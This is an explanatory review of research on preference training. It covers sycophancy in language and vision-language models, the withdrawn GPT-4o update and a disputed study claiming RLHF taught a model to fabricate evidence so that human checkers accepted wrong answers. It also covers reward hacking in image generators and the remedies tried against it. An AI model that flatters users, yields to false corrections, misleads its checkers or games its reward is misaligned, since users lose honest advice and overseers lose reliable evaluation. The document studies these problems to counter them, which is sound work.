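Raters had a weak preference for answers that agreed with the user, and some of it was justified, since the gap was about 14 points on valid factual claims in the first two collections. The worrying exception was mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's false belief about who was at fault in a quarrel, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some groups of raters therefore reward flattery when users most need correcting, although human feedback doesn't always do so.

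Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the reply. Chatbot Arena voters rate replies to their own prompts, and the 23.4-point gap is consistent with the conjecture. But the overall gap was larger in HH-RLHF, and the datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether the conjecture is right.

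A majority of votes for agreement doesn't always produce a reward model that favours it. Shapira and colleagues show that under the Bradley–Terry model the outcome depends on the average log-odds across comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one:

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If $p$ is 60% in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth, where the error is obvious, $B$ is about −0.09. The reward model will then score corrections slightly higher on average, even though most raters preferred the agreeing answer in nine of the ten pairs. A few comparisons in which the agreeing answer is plainly wrong can therefore offset many in which raters mildly favour agreement.

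The researchers had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, for each of many factual questions. Public reward models gave the answers that endorsed the belief a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

### People like the model that takes their side

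Raters may favour agreement more strongly when an answer concerns their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when users described deception or illegal acts.

In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

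In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair it. They also rated the sycophantic replies higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A thumbs-up from these participants would have accurately recorded their satisfaction, but it would also have rewarded advice that made them less likely to apologise.

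### What thumb ratings did to GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 added a thumb-rating signal and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Thumb ratings can be a useful signal and still make training favour flattery if they are given too much weight. In an invented example, the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while thumb ratings put the flattering reply 1.5 points ahead. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest reply leads by 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3). If the same two signals are weighted equally, the flattering reply leads by 0.25, and training favours it instead.

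OpenAI's checks before release were poorly suited to finding the problem because they included no test for sycophancy, and its user trial measured thumb ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The first two depend on the same kind of approval the update had trained for. Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said behaviour problems could block a launch even when user trials looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

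OpenAI published no figures for each change's separate effect, so it is unknown how much the thumb ratings contributed. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar to memory on 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

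### Talking a model out of what it sees

Vision-language models can give up a correct reading of a picture because the user disagrees. *PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025), a set of about 2,000 image questions, includes a photograph of three football players. The open models Llama 3.2 11B and Janus-Pro 7B both counted three players when asked neutrally, but answered two when the prompt suggested that number.

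PENDULUM also includes correct hints, because a model that never changes its answer isn't ideal either. Its overall measure is the swing:

$$S = |Acc_{pos} - Acc_{base}| + |Acc_{neg} - Acc_{base}|$$

The three terms are the model's accuracy with a correct hint, with no hint and with a misleading hint. A model that scores 70% unaided, 85% with correct hints and 50% with misleading ones has a swing of 35 points, but only the 20-point drop caused by misleading hints is harmful. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes MM-SY as the first test set devoted to this problem. Rahman and colleagues report that attempts to train the behaviour away on MM-SY involved a trade-off, because models that resist false corrections may also resist true ones.

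In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models that reason in writing before they answer. They asked about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes, and kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure. They then suggested a wrong answer in five ways, either with the question or after the model had replied. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong answer.

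| Model | Wrong answer given with the question | Wrong answer given after the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-4 | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 17% | 24% |

Flatly stating the wrong answer was the most effective kind of pressure. When the statement came with the question, models adopted the wrong answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 24% when the user stressed how certain they were. Models may treat a flat statement as part of the problem and an expression of certainty as the user's opinion. The flat statement was still the most effective in tests with other wordings, but the order of the weaker kinds of pressure was less clear.

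The most alarming figure is for pathology, where Claude-Sonnet-4.6 abandoned its reasoning in 95.7% of cases when the user objected after it had replied. But these were yes/no questions, and before any pressure the model had answered only 94 of 150 correctly, while guessing would get about 75. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew about 38 and got the other 56 right by guessing. Abandoning a guess is less serious than abandoning something it could see, but it would still be dangerous in a clinic, where a doctor might take the model's agreement as a second opinion.

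None of these tests shows that human feedback caused the behaviour, because they don't compare the same model before and after training on preferences. The evidence that links agreement to raters' choices comes from work on text.

### Did training make errors more convincing?

Wen and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2024, that training on human feedback can teach a language model to persuade the people checking it to accept wrong answers. In their main test, people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw which answer the model chose and its argument for that choice. One version of the model had been trained to score well on a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes.

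Training on human feedback raised the share of answers that people approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. When the model was wrong, people accepted its answer 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7% before training. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. One checker approved a false answer because of statistics the model had made up. In a programming test with a ten-minute limit, people accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

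These results no longer provide good evidence for the claim. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that encouraged reward hacking. In the programming test, for example, the code cut short about 35% of the prompts given to the model. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, the result reversed and training greatly improved accuracy. They report that the original team regards the flaws in the reward models as part of the experiment. The critics don't dispute the general idea that optimising for human approval creates incentives to mislead.

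Even before the disputed training, people accepted between 41% and 47% of the model's wrong answers about the passages. They would have accepted about half by guessing at random between the two options. They were experienced readers with a cash bonus for being right, so three minutes was too little time to check a long passage. Raters who have to search a detailed picture or a video may face the same problem.

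### Remedies and their measured effects

A length penalty is the simplest remedy, but it penalises true details as much as false ones. LLaVA-RLHF uses such a penalty, but its separate effect there is unclear.

Counterfactual training pairs are more precise. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the losing answer to add it, and kept the original winner. The reward model thus saw examples in which jargon or padding lost. After this extra training, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general test of reward models. The effect varied a great deal by feature:

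| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The method worked where reward models differed most from people's preferences. Results got slightly worse for lists, which people also liked, and for sycophancy, which the reward models already favoured less than people did. Developers should therefore measure human preferences for a feature before training against it.

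To counter sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. If endorsements score 2 and corrections score 1.5, a penalty of 0.5 removes the incentive to agree without changing the rest of the reward. They prove that the right penalty is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they haven't tested it in a full training run. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer only implies that a belief is true.

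Scoring accuracy separately addresses the problem in the two captions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, language quality and three other criteria, then combine the scores with weights suited to the question. If the short caption gets 10 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 7 for language, and the long one gets 6, 9 and 9, the long caption wins 8 to 7 with equal weights. The short one wins 8.65 to 6.9 if accuracy gets 70% of the weight and the other two get 15% each.

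Using the finished reward model to choose training pairs for LLaVA-OneVision-7B raised its MMHal-Bench score from 2.93 to 3.18, while two rival reward models raised it to 3.04 and 3.11. That gain reflects the whole method, including the correct answers available to GPT-5.2, not just the accuracy score. Human raters would also need time to check each detail, or their accuracy scores may repeat their general impression, as may have happened with the INTERMT raters.

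## What happens when training pushes a rating too far?

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a bad target for training. Researchers usually test it on ordinary pictures, but a generator in training keeps moving towards whatever scores highest, including pictures that the reward model scores far too highly.

Suppose one in a thousand of a generator's pictures has a harsh glow, and the reward model gives those pictures 1 undeserved point but otherwise scores all pictures the same. In a test on random pairs, only about one pair in 500 contains a glowing picture, so the flaw hardly affects the reward model's accuracy. A developer then trains the generator on this reward, with the usual KL penalty for drifting from the original model and a β of 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of a glowing picture rise by a factor of $e^{1/0.1}$, or about 22,000, from 1 to 999 to about 22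 to 1, so about 96% of the new pictures glow.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward hackable if maximising it can leave a model worse, by the true standard, than it was before training. It points out that reward models trained on people's choices are accurate only for pictures like those in their training data, and that training moves the generator's output away from such pictures. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the same problem in text models. The reward model learned from the initial model's outputs, which mostly deserve low rewards, so its scores become less reliable as they rise.

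*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes an image generator trained on HPSv3 that was asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added an unrequested person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. Because HPSv3 combines visual appeal and prompt match in one number, an attractive person in the picture can offset a poor match to the prompt.

### One model trained on different rewards

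In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open model that reads and generates images, on several rewards in turn. One was HPS, from the family of reward models built on the Human Preference Dataset. Another was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the image. A third was ORM, a vision-language model tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A further run combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

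Each reward mainly improved the qualities it measured. Training on HPS raised scores for looks but lowered scores for getting the right objects in the right places, and training on Grounding DINO or ORM did the reverse. The HPS version produced vivid, over-saturated pictures, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps. The other two versions produced plainer scenes with the object in the middle.

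All the versions drew distorted objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Training may not have caused these distortions, since a score for freedom from such faults did not generally collapse during training. But the score did not rise meaningfully either, so it is safer to conclude that none of the rewards did much to discourage them.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had judged that one picture had such faults and the other didn't. They then checked how often each reward model scored the faultless picture higher, counting a tie as half.

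| Reward model | Flawless picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did little better than chance. Grounding DINO could not separate 143 of the pairs and scored both items the same, because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket. ImageReward did best of the existing models, perhaps because its raters had instructions to look for misshapen things.

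ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own detector. It uses a question to prompt Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. The score is the probability of the answer "no". The researchers had a program repeatedly rewrite the question based on the mistakes it led to on about 200 labelled pictures, without retraining the model. The final wording mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. This tuning on similar pictures gave ArtifactReward an advantage over the other reward models in the table.

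Adding the detector to training made the pictures more realistic, at least by GPT-4o's grades on WISE, a public test. The table gives the grades for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. Higher grades are better.

| Reward used in training | Realism | Aesthetics | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.434 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.416 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.426 |
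| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.478 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.478 |

Training with HPS alone made the pictures prettier but less realistic, as we would expect from reward hacking. Adding ArtifactReward reversed the loss of realism but gave up much of the gain in looks, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The pattern is weaker in the 1-billion-parameter version, where HPS training raised the realism grade from 0.355 to 0.452. A poor generator may have so much room to improve that even a faulty reward helps.

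### Five million votes and a veto

Even a reward model trained on far more data than most can be pushed too far. Ban and colleagues trained theirs on votes from Arena's visitors, covering more than 100 generators and 14 months. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on this reward model alone, the score kept rising while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. They used the AI judge Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare versions saved at five points during training with the original generator, and the best version won only 50.7% of comparisons. The pictures still looked good but increasingly left out things the prompt had asked for.

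Ban and colleagues therefore added a check for requested content. A language model turned each of 10,000 training prompts into about 18 yes/no questions, and a vision-language model answered them for every generated picture. For a logo prompt, one question was whether the channel's name was clearly visible. The reward was the share of questions answered "yes".

The generator could exploit this check too. In one prompt, children's toys were supposed to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on votes and the check for requested content also put a solid wooden horse on the table, which makes "toy" easier to recognise. A second check therefore looked for unwanted content, such as objects or decoration that the prompt didn't mention. It applied only to prompts that a classifier had labelled strict, such as one for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background".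 It didn't apply to prompts like "Cat in red moccasins", which leave the rest of the picture open, so the generator could still add things to those.

After training with both checks, the researchers went through 205 of the new generator's failures and found two recurring faults. It added garbled text nobody had requested, and it drew photographic pictures when the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each and used it as a veto on the preference score:

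$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Here $z$ is the picture's preference score, in standard deviations above or below the batch average. The veto $v$ is 1 if a detector relevant to the prompt finds a fault, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the prompt asks for a storybook drawing of a fox and the generator produces a photographic image with a preference score of 1.5. The detector flags the image, so its score becomes 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. If the same image had scored −0.8, the formula would leave the score at −0.8. A storybook drawing that scored 1.5 would keep that score.

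Passing the detectors adds nothing to a picture's reward, so the generator can't raise its reward by optimizing for them. With a bonus for passing instead, the win rate against the original generator was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

The comparisons below, again judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, show what each part of the reward contributed. The margins of error are about ±2.5 points.

| Reward used to train FLUX.2-dev | Win rate against the original |
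|---|---|
| Requested content only | 36.6% |
| Votes only | 50.7% |
| Votes and requested content | 58.9% |
| Votes, requested content and unwanted content | 64.2% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% |

The two content checks account for nearly all of the improvement. Using the detectors as a veto worked much better than using them as a bonus, but no better overall than leaving them out. The veto brought more wins for clean text and fewer for composition, which is presumably why averaging the two versions helped. A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave the final version a smaller win rate of 57.2%.

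The checks mattered more than the size of the vote collection. With both checks in place, a reward model trained on about 10,000 votes gave a win rate of 53.7%, one trained on 100,000 gave 60.7%, and one trained on the full collection gave 64.2%.

The version of FLUX.2-dev without vetoes gained 57 of the final version's 69 points in Arena's public voting, and the remaining 12 are within the margin of error. The researchers used no vetoes for Ideogram-4, which gained 20 points, because they found no clear hacking in its pictures. It did need an extra reward for correct spelling, since training had damaged its ability to write text. When trained on votes alone, it won only 26.6% of comparisons with the original model.

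Arena supplied the training prompts as well as the votes for training and testing. If its visitors share a bias toward attractive faces, for example, the trained generators will draw more of them, and this will appear as progress on the leaderboard. Ban and colleagues also tested FLUX.2-dev on 791 prompts from another collection, where it won 60.1% of comparisons. This makes the gain less likely to depend on Arena's prompts, though the judge was again an AI model.

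### When the pictures become alike

A generator can also earn high rewards by drawing good pictures that all look the same. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference mode collapse. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes it to reward models scoring each picture separately. If one picture of a fox scores 23 and nine different ones score 22 each, ten copies of the first earn more in total than the ten different pictures. Liu and colleagues found that variety can collapse even when picture quality doesn't, so a developer who checks only quality may miss it.

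To measure the collapse, Chen, Hu and colleagues wrote DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, painting styles, numbers of objects or kinds of lighting. It has four measures:

- Face similarity is the average similarity between generated faces, according to a face-recognition network. Lower means more varied.
- Style coverage compares the range of painting styles in the generated pictures with the range in real paintings.
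- Layout variety is higher when objects appear in different places in different pictures for the same prompt.
- Tonal variety adds up how much the pictures differ in saturation, brightness and contrast, using the standard deviation of each.

The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods, including Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO and a similar method called DanceGRPO. D²-Align is their own.

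| Generator | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety | HPSv2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, before training | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward but had the least variety on every measure, with style coverage down by three quarters. Twenty evaluators compared sets of pictures from five generators and picked the set that best showed the requested range of lighting and colour. They chose the original FLUX.1-dev's set 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO's 7.7% of the time.

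Three of the four measures compare pictures made from different prompts, so they mostly test whether a generator still follows varied requests. A generator could do well on them and still produce nearly the same picture each time it is given the same prompt, such as "a fox".

D²-Align changes the reward. HPSv2.1 turns the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how closely the two point in the same direction. The researchers noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an over-glossy picture. Instead of searching for more such words, they learned a correction $b$ to the prompt's embedding $e$. With their settings, and leaving out some rescaling, the reward model compares the picture with

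$$\tilde{e} = e + 2b$$

The method first fits the correction $b$ with the generator fixed, choosing the value that gives the generator's existing pictures the highest scores. It then fixes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected reward. One way to understand the correction is that it moves the reward model's ideal towards pictures the generator already draws, so the generator has less to gain from making them extremely glossy.

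The correction may not fully explain why D²-Align kept more variety than DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. D²-Align trained the generator for only 20 steps, while the other two ran for 300. Their steps work differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but SRPO, which also ran for 20 steps, kept more variety than DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO on all four measures. Chen, Hu and colleagues did find that D²-Align performed better with the correction than without it.

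Other methods reward variety directly. *DiverseGRPO* describes a reward that depends on the whole set of pictures for a prompt. He and colleagues keep the usual score for each picture relative to its group, but if that score is positive they multiply it by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour:

$$A_i' = A_i \times d_i \quad \text{if } A_i > 0$$

If two fox pictures both have an $A$ of 1, but one is 0.1 from its closest match and the other is 0.3, training reinforces the second three times as strongly. Negative scores stay the same, so the generator isn't rewarded for drawing something both bad and unusual. On a task that required the right objects in the right arrangement, this method raised the researchers' variety measure from 19.98 to 24.95, above the untrained generator's 21.84, without lowering accuracy.

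Which drawing steps are trained also matters. Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) argue in *iADD* that training only the late steps, as some earlier researchers recommended, can reduce variety. They begin with a few early steps, where training most influences the finished picture, and gradually add more. At any given level of variety, their pictures matched the prompts better than those of two rival methods, whose pictures became cartoonish and over-saturated as the reward rose. They tested image generation on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, so the result may not carry over to current generators.

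### How well the KL penalty works

Researchers have mostly tested the remedies for reward hacking separately, on different generators and rewards. The evidence is clearest for the KL penalty. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps to spell words correctly in pictures, and checked for damage with reward models that played no direct part in the reward. The table shows the results from one of these models, HPSv3.

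| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 score | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 92% | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| KL penalty | 86% | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Selective KL penalty | 92% | 9.75 | 21.60 |

Without a penalty, the generator learned to spell but drew worse and less varied pictures. The ordinary penalty prevented nearly all of this damage but lowered accuracy by six points. Longer training can recover part of that loss, since Liu and colleagues found that a generator with a well-chosen penalty could match the reward of one without it if it trained longer.

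The penalty has drawbacks, though. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that finding the right strength takes a lot of computation and that the penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that a strong penalty may pull a generator back towards low-quality pictures when the original model, which serves as the reference, is much weaker than the version people normally use.

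The selective penalty in the last row, part of the GARDO method, tries to avoid these costs. It applies only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose rewards look most suspicious. To find them, He and colleagues compare how a picture ranks under the training reward and under two other reward models:

$$U = w - \frac{w_1 + w_2}{2}$$

Here $w$ is the share of the batch that the picture beats on the training reward, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares it beats on the other two rewards. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on spelling but only 20% and 30% on the others has a $U$ of 0.70, so it would probably receive the penalty. The method also occasionally replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator.

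This works only if the other reward models detect the fault. He and colleagues used ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score, which were only 68% and 42% accurate on Hong and colleagues' pairs, so they could easily fail to penalize a distorted racket.

He and colleagues also found a simple way to improve the Flow-GRPO formula, which divides each picture's score by the standard deviation of its group. Three fox pictures that score 22.00, 22.01 and 22.02 therefore get the same values as three that score 21, 22 and 23, and the generator learns as much from a meaningless difference as from a large one. In the run without a penalty, leaving out the division raised the HPSv3 score from 8.11 to 8.32, still well below the untrained generator's 9.70.

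### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the pictures get worse. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator only on CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, and tracked two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, during training.

| Training steps | CLIP | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
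| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

A developer who stopped at step 200 would get almost half of the final gain in CLIP with almost no loss in the other scores. But the CLIP score doesn't show when to stop, so the developer needs another measure or a person to look at the pictures.

Early stopping also can't make a weak reward useful. Ban and colleagues picked the best of five saved versions in every run, but the best one trained on votes alone only matched the original generator. Ba and colleagues object more generally that stopping early doesn't remove the cause of the hacking. Liu and colleagues found that the KL penalty isn't equivalent to early stopping, since it let them keep training to a high reward while preserving quality.

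### Using several rewards

Combining rewards makes reward hacking harder because a trick that raises one may not raise another. Commercial developers use this approach. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate reward models for different qualities, each trained on its own set of human preferences. One of them penalises pictures that omit or contradict part of the prompt.

The results depend heavily on which rewards a developer combines. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS made Janus-Pro's pictures more realistic but left them over-saturated and distorted, because neither reward reliably penalises those faults. Adding ArtifactReward helped more because it does penalise them. Extra rewards can also slow learning. When He and colleagues gave spelling 80% of the weight and two general scores 10% each, the generator learned to spell much more slowly.

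An average can also hide the damage, since a large gain on one reward can outweigh losses on the others. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the share of pictures that improve on every reward. With their method, 48% of pictures improved on two rewards together but only 17% on all four.

They blame reward hacking partly on the use of one target score for all prompts, even though some prompts can't produce pictures that score as high as others. The formula they criticise subtracts the reward from a constant target. The constant doesn't affect training by itself, because it drops out when the developer calculates how to adjust the weights. But pushing every picture's score up without limit could still lead to reward hacking. Their remedy is to generate several pictures for each prompt, find those that no other picture beats across all the rewards, and train the model to move the rest towards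 them. Human evaluators preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons.

Ba and colleagues also recommend dropping reward models that predict people's choices poorly. On two collections of human preferences, CLIP was right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and two newer models, ICT and HP, 88%. ICT and one of the collections come from an earlier paper by Ba and others, so the comparison may favour ICT. Arena's reward model shows that high accuracy isn't enough protection.

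### Asking people again

New human ratings address the cause most directly. If the generator has learned to draw pictures that the reward model misjudges, people can rate those pictures and the developer can retrain the reward model on their ratings. *RLHF Deciphered* describes this as effective for text models but expensive and slow.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of the process for an agent that learned to build towers with people. After the first round, the researchers collected another 66,000 episodes with the resulting agent, annotated them, and added them to the old data to train a new reward model and agent.

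Ban and colleagues used a much cheaper version of the same idea. They reviewed 205 of the trained generator's failures and wrote detectors for the two faults they found, instead of collecting thousands of new votes. For a small team, the best use of limited money is probably a moderate KL penalty, a separate check on prompt content and a regular look at the pictures.

More ratings can't remove a bias that the raters share. If people like the harsh glow in the opening example, they will vote for it again in the next round.

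## Does giving feedback change people's trust in a model?

People who correct a model see its mistakes, so they may trust it less, or they may use it more because they know they can fix those mistakes. Experiments have found both effects, partly because researchers measure different things and call them all trust.

Trust is what people say they expect of a model, and reliance is whether they use its output. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice, and adds that how much people should rely on advice depends on its accuracy. Trust or reliance is warranted when it matches the model's accuracy.

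Suppose a vision-language model answers 100 questions about photographs and gets 80 right. A user who expects it to be right 60% of the time trusts it too little. If the same user accepts 95 of the answers without checking, they rely on it too much. Even if they accepted exactly 80, they could still accept wrong answers and reject right ones. If they picked the 80 at random, about 16 of them would be wrong, and about 16 of the 20 rejected answers would be right.

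How much people trust a model can differ from how much they rely on it. Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Vision-Language Models*, point out that people may think a machine does a task better than they do and still do it themselves, as when drivers choose a manual gear shift. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) warns that evidence about an AI's performance can change what people say about it without changing how much they rely on it. Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as when a model takes the user's side in a quarrel.

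### Two experiments with opposite results

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 crowdworkers 90 images in three rounds. A system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face, but the researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and made 18 of the 90 results wrong by boxing objects that weren't faces or leaving faces without a box.

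All participants judged whether each result was right, and about half also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it "updated". They told the others only that their answers would go to the researchers.

The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Trust was each person's average agreement with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably." Whether people made corrections explained 4.9% of the variation in trust, a gap of just under half a standard deviation. It explained 3.5% of the variation in how far people's accuracy estimates were from the truth.

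Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that letting people change a model's output made them more willing to use it. The model predicted American high school students' percentile scores on a standardised maths test, and did not involve images. Participants knew that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

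Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to take its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

| | Honeycutt and colleagues | Dietvorst and colleagues, first study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 crowdworkers | 288 people in a university laboratory |
| What they could change | Boxes around faces | Forecasts, within limits |
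| What the change affected | Later rounds, supposedly | The forecast that set their bonus |
| Main measure | Stated trust and estimated accuracy | Choice between the model and their own forecasts |
| Result | Lower trust, by about 0.45 standard deviations | Use of the model rose from 32% to 76% |

A second study by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed over the model's forecasts. The model was chosen by 47% of people when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when they could adjust them by 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust them by only 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce the model's average error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control but not needed much.

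This extra use was warranted because the model forecast better than people did. In a third study, with 818 people, those who chose to rely on themselves in the second round were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10, and 20.3 for those who could adjust it as much as they liked. But in the second study, people who could adjust the model by 10 percentiles were far more likely to choose it than people who couldn't adjust it at all, yet their final forecasts were not significantly closer to the model's.

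### Why correcting and adjusting may differ

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors more easily when they have to correct them. Someone who has to draw a box around a missed face spends longer on that picture than on one the system got right. Everyone in the experiment had to look for errors, so this explanation depends on the extra time spent fixing them. Annoyance at the extra work could have the same effect.

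The 2020 experiment couldn't separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing the system was learning, because only the people who made corrections believed it was. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan separated the two in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) by adding people who corrected boxes without expecting any update, and people who expected an update but only answered yes or no. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference to trust or estimated accuracy. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, although its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

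That fits the memory explanation, but the experiment did not clearly reproduce the loss of trust. The paper's abstract presents lower trust as a finding, although the difference was not statistically significant. With 107 participants, the experiment had about a one-in-three chance of missing an effect of the original size, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. Two of its four groups also reused data from 2020, so it isn't an independent check. The evidence that correcting an image system lowers trust in it therefore rests mainly on one experiment.

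Control may also explain the difference. In Dietvorst and colleagues' study, participants changed forecasts that determined their pay, while in Honeycutt and colleagues' study they corrected results that nobody was going to use, with only the promise of better results later.

Errors were also easier to see in the face task than in the forecasting task. A missed face is obvious, but nobody can tell that a forecast of the 60th percentile is wrong until the student's score is known. In the first two forecasting studies, people chose whether to use the model before seeing any of its forecasts, so they had no specific errors to remember.

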